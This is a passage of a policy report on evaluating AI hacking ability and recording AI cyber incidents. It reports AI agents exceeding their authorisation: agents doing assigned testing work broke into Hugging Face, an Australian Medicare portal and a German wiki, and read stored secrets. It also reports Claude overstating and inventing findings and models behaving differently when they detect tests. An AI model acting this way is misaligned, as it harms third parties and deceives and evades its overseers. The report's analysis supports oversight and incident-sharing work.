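The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI reported that the number of serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. These organisations had used Mythos Preview to check their code, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million of free use of its models for that purpose. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

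The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because code examined so thoroughly may have few flaws left for any tool to find. A better test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget. Epoch AI did find that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so people needed less time to check its findings.

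### The models of autumn 2026

The AI Security Institute responded to these results by building harder ranges. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route that the designers had planted for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

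The institute expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin give the following results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
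| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, since they imply a true success rate of at least about 74 per cent. According to the institute, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

Several conditions helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup mistake initially gave them more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no passwords. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but less to search. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions. The institute still regards the result as a minimum, because a model that passes a test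 may be able to do more than the test required.

The institute said that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, seems to contradict this. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that it did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. Both findings can be true, since neither "hardened" nor "many" has an agreed definition. One tester may count a network with good automatic controls and no guards as hardened, while another may not. Governments that each read only one of the two results could therefore reach very different conclusions about how safe their own well-protected networks are.

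GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, the two models scored almost the same, at 52 and 51 per cent respectively. A network with an alert security team may therefore have lost less of its protection than the Zero Energy results alone suggest.

### How far behind open-weight models are

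Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict how people use the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can use a given ability without restrictions.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from four months earlier on single challenges and one from almost seven months earlier on the cyber range The Last Ones. The institute trusted the second comparison less because it has far fewer ranges than single challenges. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models'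 performance, so the true lag may have been slightly shorter.

A model's cost may matter to attackers as much as its capability. At advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus $85 for similar closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable on the range, performing below a closed model from seven months earlier.

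The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, followed by its weights in November. On three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. On one of these ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 completed two, as Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

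The lag had thus stayed about the same, while the models that anyone can download had become much more skilled. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks.

### Why results do not carry over from one tester to another

A government that receives another country's test result has to know a good deal about how the testers got it. Even tests with similar names and similar targets measure different things, as Epoch AI's descriptions show:

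| Test | What the model faces | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, with standard protections on | Share of a 16-part ladder reached |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws in V8, Linux and other programs, with standard protections off | Full control of the target, or nothing |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step simulated network without defenders | Average number of steps completed |
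| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 15 simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts |

A model that often completes only some of the steps towards a full exploit could score well on ExploitBench but get zero on ExploitGym. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws can be fully exploited, so a score of 65 per cent may be close to perfect.

Token limits can also distort test results. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the AI Security Institute's six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. A laboratory that spends little on testing may report that a model cannot do something that an attacker with more money could get it to do.

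The same model's results can vary even within one institute. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent on expert-level challenges. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent in the institute's later comparison with GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 per cent. GPT-5.5's score is below Mythos Preview's April score and above its later one, but both differences are too small to support a ranking.

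Testing a closed model with its safeguards off shows the most it could do, for instance in the hands of its developer or of someone who has stolen it, but ordinary users of the public version will get less. For an open-weight model, the result is close to what users can get, because they can remove the safeguards themselves. A table that ranks both kinds of model with safeguards off is therefore a fair comparison of skill but a poor guide to which model criminals are more likely to use.

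Tests also become less useful once most leading models get nearly everything right, because the scores no longer show which models are more capable. This happened to the institute's single challenges. A country that adopts an older test to save money may find that every new model passes it. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in real use.

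### Joint tests and Chinese evaluations

Institutes can get around these problems by testing the same model together. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it was well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

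Both governments could rely on these figures without converting one country's scores into the other's. However, because of the way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. They based their overall estimate of its cyber skill on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models drew on many more tasks, so Kimi K3's estimate had a wider margin of error. On the scale they used, 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would solve it about 91 per cent of the time if it scored 400 points higher.

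A wider group of institutes has worked on testing methods. In 2025, the third joint exercise of their international network brought together Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK to test AI agents. The UK led the part on cybersecurity. The participants used public tests and focused on how to run them well, so the exercise was more useful for agreeing on procedures than for deciding which models were dangerous. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute and its Australian counterpart also agreed to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings.

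In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, assessed Chinese and foreign models in 2025 against a "yellow line" (an early warning) and a "red line" (an intolerable risk). It found that none had crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks. Like OpenAI, the laboratory set its levels in advance, but a position below the yellow line cannot be converted into a number of steps on The Last Ones or a level in OpenAI's framework. The finding has also aged quickly. If the length of cyber tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about tenfold in 16 months.

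Chinese experts have called for evaluation results that other countries can compare and check. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a Chinese-led programme with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge and contributors from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. It recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and that developers test for dangerous abilities and set thresholds before release where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its survey of 24 countries found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation.

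This is close to what the British and American institutes are trying to do, so the principle of testing before release is a plausible starting point for agreement. However, the conference's report leaves out military uses of AI. A test such as The Last Ones measures a skill as useful to an intelligence agency as to a criminal, and a government that shares its full test methods and results may also reveal what its own hackers could do with the same model.

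## Recording what attackers and AI agents have actually done

A test can show that a model is able to take over a simulated company network, but not whether anyone has used the model against a real company or whether such an attack would have failed without it. Test results may overstate the danger because most tests have no active defenders, or understate it because they leave out the tools and human help that real attackers can add to a model.

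In its July 2026 white paper, the Paris Peace Forum argues that governments mainly lack evidence on how well AI misuse works, how much it adds to what attackers could already do, and how much damage it causes. The Forum is less interested in how many attackers use AI, because governments can now assume that they do. Attackers differ in how much of the work they hand over to AI. In assistive use, a person directs every step and the model helps with tasks such as writing messages or code. In agentic use, a person sets the goal and checks in from time to time. In fully autonomous use, the model works without human direction or checks. The Forum found that most observed misuse was assistive or early agentic, and full autonomy was still uncommon outside the laboratory.

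### Three points of observation

The first of the Forum's three points of observation is the model's developer. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can keep records of activity (telemetry), including users' requests, their attempts to get past the safeguards and signs of automated abuse. These records give the developer the most direct evidence of what attackers are trying to do, but the developer rarely learns whether they succeed.

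Network-security firms monitor traffic into, out of and within an organisation's network, so they can notice an intruder moving around inside or sending data out. They cannot see what the intruder asked an AI model beforehand. Very fast activity may suggest automation, but it does not show that a language model was involved, because attackers were automating their work long before such models existed.

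Endpoint-security firms record which programs run on laptops and servers and which files those programs open. Because they monitor the attacked devices directly, they often know best what an intruder took. However, malware written by an AI model can look the same on a device as malware written by a person.

Evidence of AI use therefore tends to get lost between companies. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write a polite letter to a hospital's accounts department, and an employee there gives away a password. The chatbot's developer has a record of someone asking for a business letter, the network firm has one of a visit to an unfamiliar website, and the device firm has one of files opened at an odd hour. None of these records shows that AI contributed to a theft. Someone would have to match the developer's record with those of the other firms to find that out. The Paris Peace Forum notes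 that the companies keep their records in different formats and on different time scales, under different laws and secrecy rules.

Defenders also have little reason to do this matching during an attack, when their job is to get the intruder out. Many victims could not help much anyway. Gérôme Billois, of the consultancy Wavestone, writes in the white paper that most of the large companies the firm advises hardly monitor how AI systems are used on their networks. Even complete matched records might not show whether AI had made a fraudulent message more persuasive or an exploit quicker to write. The Forum expects pooled records to be more useful for showing how threats change over time than for proving that AI was involved in a particular case.

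The developer of an open-weight model can at best infer misuse later, from traces that others find. The Forum reports that malicious activity is moving towards these models. This shift can make developers' records misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose attackers carry out 100 AI-assisted operations in one year, 80 of them with hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. The next year they carry out 150, but only 60 with hosted models. Developers' records would show misuse falling by a quarter, although it had risen by half.

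Another problem is a grey market in which, according to the Forum, intermediaries open many accounts under false details and resell access to the leading commercial models. The developer still receives the requests but does not know who is making them, so it may treat several customers as one or count the same customer more than once.

### What the industry's figures count

Two figures in the white paper seem to fill part of this gap. AI-enabled attackers carried out about 89 per cent more operations in 2025 than in the year before. In the fastest intrusions, the median time from first entry to data theft fell to 72 minutes, about a quarter of the previous year's. The Paris Peace Forum credits the first figure to "consolidated industry telemetry" and the second to "leading incident-response practitioners", but its reference list attributes each to a single company. The first is from CrowdStrike,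 which mainly sells device security. The second is from Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, which is best known for network security. The Forum says that both kinds of security company find it hard to establish whether an attacker used AI.

CrowdStrike's figure covers more than 250 groups that it tracks. If these groups carried out 1,000 attacks each year and used AI in 100 of them in the first year and 189 in the second, AI-enabled operations would rise by 89 per cent without any increase in the total number of attacks or their success rate. This may explain part of the increase CrowdStrike reported, which the Forum attributes partly to state-linked groups that were already under observation and had added AI to their usual methods. The count would also rise if analysts became better at recognising AI use. The percentage alone does not show how common AI-enabled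 operations are, because a rise from 9 to 17 is also 89 per cent.

Unit 42 drew its 72-minute figure from more than 750 serious incidents. Organisations tend to call in outside investigators when an attack has gone badly, so the sample probably contains few attacks that failed early. The figure is also the median of only the fastest intrusions, so the typical case in the sample took longer.

Neither figure measures uplift, because neither compares similar attacks with and without AI. If the fastest attackers who used AI took 70 minutes and the fastest who worked without it took 75, most of the fourfold change would have some other cause. One possible cause is the ready-made attack tools that, according to the white paper, are sold in underground markets.

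Both companies sell protection, so they benefit commercially from alarming numbers. Their figures still deserve attention because few other organisations investigate so many intrusions, but the commercial interest is a reason to ask why a company published one number and not another. A median for all 750 incidents would have been less dramatic but more useful to a government planning its defences.

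Other common statistics have similar limits. KELA, a firm that monitors criminal forums, found that mentions of malicious AI tools roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, but a mention can be an advertisement, a boast or a complaint that the tool does not work. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at about 4.4 million dollars in 2025, and at more than 10 million in the United States. The Forum acknowledges that most such estimates do not separate out the part due to AI.

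Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reached a similarly worrying conclusion in November. As a public agency, ENISA has no products to sell, but if several reports rely on the same few companies for their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The CrowdStrike and Unit 42 figures are also ageing, since both appeared in February 2026, two months before the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview.

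### How the best-known incidents came to light

Individual cases can show things that yearly totals cannot, including who noticed an attack and how long everyone else had to wait.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | September 2025 | Anthropic | November 2025, from Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September 2026, from the Australian prime minister |
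| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July 2026, from Hugging Face; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Unclear, but some OpenAI staff knew for weeks | By 7 September 2026, from the press |

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign as the developer of Claude, the model the attackers used. It could see more of the attack than a developer usually can, because Claude carried out much of it and the results came back through Anthropic's servers. Agents may improve the evidence in this way, as long as the model is hosted.

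Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Several security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers used, for others to compare with their own records. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger so that governments would restrict open-weight models. These objections do not show that the account was wrong, and Anthropic had volunteered some unflattering details, including that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. But other companies and governments had to decide whether to trust a developer that competes with open-weight models and sells its own models for cyber defence, and whether to accept its attribution of the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

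Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work measures how the work was divided, although it is sometimes taken as a measure of uplift. A well-staffed intelligence agency using people alone might have reached the same thirty organisations, or only three, and the estimate is consistent with both.

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first account of the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which stated that an autonomous AI agent had run the attack from beginning to end. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, and the activity matched what security experts had predicted of an AI attacker. So a victim can sometimes recognise AI from its own records. However, Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one.

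Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agent was behind the intrusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hugging Face learned only that week who was responsible. Although OpenAI had the best view of its own models, it found out about the intrusion after Hugging Face did. According to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

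OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before that, another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

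The known extent of the damage grew for six weeks. On 16 July Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's and Hugging Face's first accounts differed over how the agent had got in. By 28 July the agent was known to have compromised a customer of another firm, Modal Labs. By 26 August OpenAI had established that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Axios dates one step of that internal break-in to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems.

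Safeguards on commercial models made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with leading hosted models, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that the AI Security Institute had also tested, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. The same privacy hides an attacker's use of an open-weight model from its developer. If the intruder had run such a model on rented computers, no developer would have had the records to solve the case, and Hugging Face might still not know which model was used.

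Australian agencies missed the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing its records of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the risks of AI agents, prompted by the Hugging Face case. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but nobody in the government heard about it until almost seven weeks after the notice.

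Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI twelve days after the notification email (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since been made public. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. The government's inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies had failed to detect the intrusion.

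Albanese said the intrusion happened on 18 July, according to ABC News, but documents released in parliament two months later gave the date as 19 June. A record based on the September news reports would have been wrong by a month and would have made OpenAI seem considerably quicker to come forward than it was.

The German case became public only because journalists pursued it. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

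After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would therefore show a sharp rise in the second half of 2026. Some of that rise might reflect more capable agents, but some must come from companies searching old records and deciding to publish what they found. No comparable search exists for open-weight models, because no one holds the records.

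### Attempts at a common record

Police have the longest experience of collecting reports of cyber incidents from many countries. INTERPOL's 2025 assessment for Africa, summarised in the Paris Peace Forum's white paper, lists ransomware, online scams and phishing as the main threats, with AI-driven fraud and digital sex crimes as emerging ones. The 2026 assessment for Asia and the South Pacific gives more weight to scams that use faked voices and video, and to industrial-scale fraud run from compounds where criminal groups hold people and force them to work. INTERPOL regards AI as speeding up existing criminal markets rather than as a separate kind of threat.

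These assessments cover harms that AI companies rarely see, but they depend on victims coming forward. People blackmailed with sexual images often stay silent out of shame. INTERPOL also finds it hard to compare trends between countries. A rise in reported sextortion might come from more blackmail, more convincing fake images, or police becoming easier to talk to.

Public databases start from news reports instead. The AI Incident Database gathers press coverage of each case, and its Hugging Face entry includes later articles about Modal Labs and other affected services. Readers can follow how the reported facts changed, but an incident no journalist has heard of is unlikely to appear.

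The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has gone further towards a standard format. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly have done so. The harms covered are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which countries can use alongside their own laws. Countries that fill in the same criteria could at least compare their records field by field.

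Even when organisations record incidents in a shared form, they may classify them differently. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in its incident monitor, which uses AI to summarise and label news reports and warns that the results are not official OECD views. The entry classes the intrusion as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Many governments would reserve that term for power grids and hospitals, and might not apply it to a site where researchers share models. The only severity label is "AI incident", which distinguishes actual harm from possible harm but does not show how serious the harm was. The summary also states that no customer data was stolen, although Hugging Face was still assessing this on 16 July.

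The entry also has no fields for the facts that matter most in judging AI-cyber risk: whether the usual safeguards were on, whether a person chose the target, and who discovered the intrusion. A government could not use such entries to find out how often agents attack without instructions.

The Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched its own attempt, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), on 8 July. Its contributors include Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense, the Cyber Threat Alliance and several research and civil society groups. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* describes one of its main goals as a quick-response coalition. The white paper describes something more modest, a periodic synthesis of what partners already publish or choose to share. A synthesis is easier to organise because each company keeps control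 of its own data. But a yearly one would have been little help to Australia in June, and the network cannot correct for what its partners leave out.

INTAiC's main product is to be an AI-Cyber Threat Index, updated every year, to supply the evidence on misuse that the Forum finds lacking. The white paper lists five kinds of evidence that it could use:

- developers' records of malicious requests and attempts to get past safeguards
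- the behaviour of malicious software and the success rates of phishing campaigns
- data on which software flaws attackers are exploiting or are likely to exploit, and how quickly
- prices and products on underground markets
- anonymised records of harm, including harm to hospitals, charities and local governments

This combination would cover more of an attack than any single company can see. The Forum expects the second kind of evidence to measure uplift, but the success rate of AI-written phishing is informative only when compared with the rate for phishing written by people. The last kind may be the most useful for prevention, because if losses at hospitals double, governments have a reason to protect hospitals even when nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

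The index also has a gap, because it covers misuse. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were doing work their developer had given them, so a search of OpenAI's records for malicious customers would probably have missed both. The white paper discusses the danger that autonomous systems will depart from their developers' intentions, but none of the five kinds of evidence is designed to count such cases.

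The Paris Peace Forum promised to present the first index at its annual meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026. It is unclear whether the index appeared on schedule, so its methods and findings cannot yet count as shared evidence.

Better incident reporting has broad support. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements to AI security. They ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The agenda also calls for common terminology. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but this concern applies less to incident sharing than to the proposals on auditing and security testing, which one of those companies sells. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety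 Priorities* (2026) reports that participants in talks in Paris, including heads of government and AI company leaders, backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

An agreement to report incidents would still need to specify what a report must contain. The cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a useful system of categories would first separate incidents by what people had asked the AI to do. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets. In the Hugging Face case, they had asked for an attack, but not on that company, and in the Medicare case, they had asked only for research. Counting all three simply as AI-enabled attacks would group together problems that need different remedies. A report would also have to state whether the model was hosted or open-weight and which safeguards were on, so that readers didn't mistake a test with the safeguards removed for ordinary use.

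The format would need separate dates for the event, its discovery, the notification of the victim and publication. If only the publication date is recorded, the Medicare intrusion appears to have happened in September, after the Hugging Face incident, when it actually came first. Finally, the format would have to accept "unknown" as an answer and allow corrections. Hugging Face could then have filed an accurate report on 16 July with the model marked "unknown", and OpenAI could have added the model five days later.

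## What governments and companies keep from one another

Some facts are missing from incident records because a government or company has decided to withhold them. Governments withhold intelligence and knowledge of software flaws that their own agencies use. Companies withhold records that a competitor could copy or a court could use against them, and they choose who may work with their strongest models. They usually have a defensible reason, but the people making a joint assessment must then do without the missing facts or accept them unverified.

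### Software flaws that states hold

An agency that discovers a zero-day can tell the software's maker, who will patch it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into other countries' systems. The United States decides case by case through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that obtains a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board from about ten departments and agencies, among them the CIA, Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury. The board weighs how many people rely on the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, and how much intelligence the country would lose by disclosing it. If the board chooses disclosure, the maker should normally hear within seven working days. Otherwise, the board reconsiders every year.

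For some security flaws, government agencies never choose between disclosure and secrecy, because they learned of the flaws under confidentiality agreements with contractors or foreign partners. US intelligence officials have said that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 budget year, but have not said how many the agencies kept secret.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years, until hackers stole the code it used to exploit the flaw and published it in 2017. Others soon built that code into a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the worm disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the worm spread, but many organisations had not installed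 it.

China requires companies to report security flaws to the government. Three Chinese authorities jointly issued the rules, which took effect in September 2021, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*. The Record summarises them as requiring vendors to pass every report of a flaw to the industry ministry within two days. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* describes a wider duty that covers anyone in China who finds a flaw. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* treats the two-day deadline as current law and applies it to network operators.

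Two days is rarely enough to write and distribute a patch, so the ministry learns of many flaws while users are still exposed. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has warned that China could pass the reports straight to state hackers, according to B2B Cyber Security. The think tank's experts also suspected that the ministry's database was the source of a steady supply of new zero-days, but outsiders cannot inspect the database to confirm this.

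In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to taking part. This arrangement differs from the Chinese rule in that Anthropic joins by choice and the stated purpose is repair. But officials in Beijing could still raise a similar question about whether the NSA sees the reports before the patches are ready.

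Undisclosed flaws distort any joint estimate of how likely an attack is. Suppose five governments pool what they know about an operating system, and each lists two serious flaws but withholds a third. Their report would count at most ten flaws when they know of up to fifteen, and the missing flaws would be the ones that somebody probably has a working exploit for.

AI may reduce the value of these private stocks of flaws. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious flaws in under a month, some over twenty years old. As such tools spread, a rival is more likely to find a flaw that a government has kept secret, and the software's maker is more likely to patch it. A government that decided to keep a flaw secret in 2023 may therefore have good reason to disclose it now.

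### Classified intelligence and tests

Governments classify what their spies learn about foreign hackers, because the details could expose an informant or a tapped network. They have also begun to classify tests of AI models. The Paris Peace Forum reports that CAISI, the American testing institute, has assessed dozens of leading models, some in classified settings. An executive order of June 2026 added a secret process in which the NSA measures models' cyber skills, with findings shared only "as appropriate".

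The NSA's caution is understandable, because test tasks taken from real operations would show which systems it knows how to enter, and a foreign agency could learn from the scores which model was most worth stealing. But a government that relies on such results in a joint assessment is asking the others to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Close allies may accept it because their own agencies have seen similar material, but Brazil or Kenya would have nothing to check it against. The assessment could at least mark which judgements rest on evidence a participant withheld, so that readers could discount them as they saw fit.

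### Company secrets and fear of the courts

Even the US government depends on companies for much of what it knows about leading models. CyberScoop reports concern that federal agencies were relying too heavily on AI developers to explain the technology and the threats. A few national institutes and approved testers can now see more of how models behave under attack, but other researchers get only what developers agree to share.

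Some of this secrecy protects the public. A developer that published a working jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, would be giving it to criminals. Secrecy about customers is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it was adding to its programme for defenders. A power company may not want to advertise that it is searching its systems for security flaws, but without the names a government cannot easily tell which of its essential services are getting help.

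Fear of legal trouble discourages openness most when a company is at fault. Australia's inquiry into the Medicare intrusion was to consider criminal charges against OpenAI, and other developers have probably noticed. A developer at fault has to weigh the victim's need for a quick and full account against the chance that a prosecutor will use it against the company.

Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging disclosure. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The protection doesn't extend to crimes. A similar scheme for AI developers could cover an agent that accidentally accesses the wrong server, provided that the victim still learns who was responsible. A regulator would have to decide how careless a developer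 could be before an incident no longer counted as an accident.

### Early access for chosen defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws. OpenAI followed with a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber and a trusted-access programme for defenders whose identity it had verified.

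| Programme | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Glasswing, from April | About 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft; also US government agencies and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Glasswing, from June | About 150 more, in countries including Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK; also NATO and the EU agency ENISA |
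| OpenAI's programme | Verified defenders; OpenAI also agreed to give the European Commission access |

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) names eleven April partners, all American. *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* (Durán, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that listed fifteen countries for June, relying on one unnamed person. None of them is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia. Anthropic spoke of "more than 15 countries", so the list may be incomplete.

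Governments outside the first group objected within weeks. No Indian bank, agency or technology company had access, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reports that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, confirmed talks with Washington and Anthropic. In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel argued that "all relevant institutions" should have the model, partly to avoid distorting competition. The Bundesbank also argued, according to The Next Web, that European banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker who had Mythos unless they had it too.

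### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had extensive safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order.

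Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Read literally, the directive also barred non-US staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

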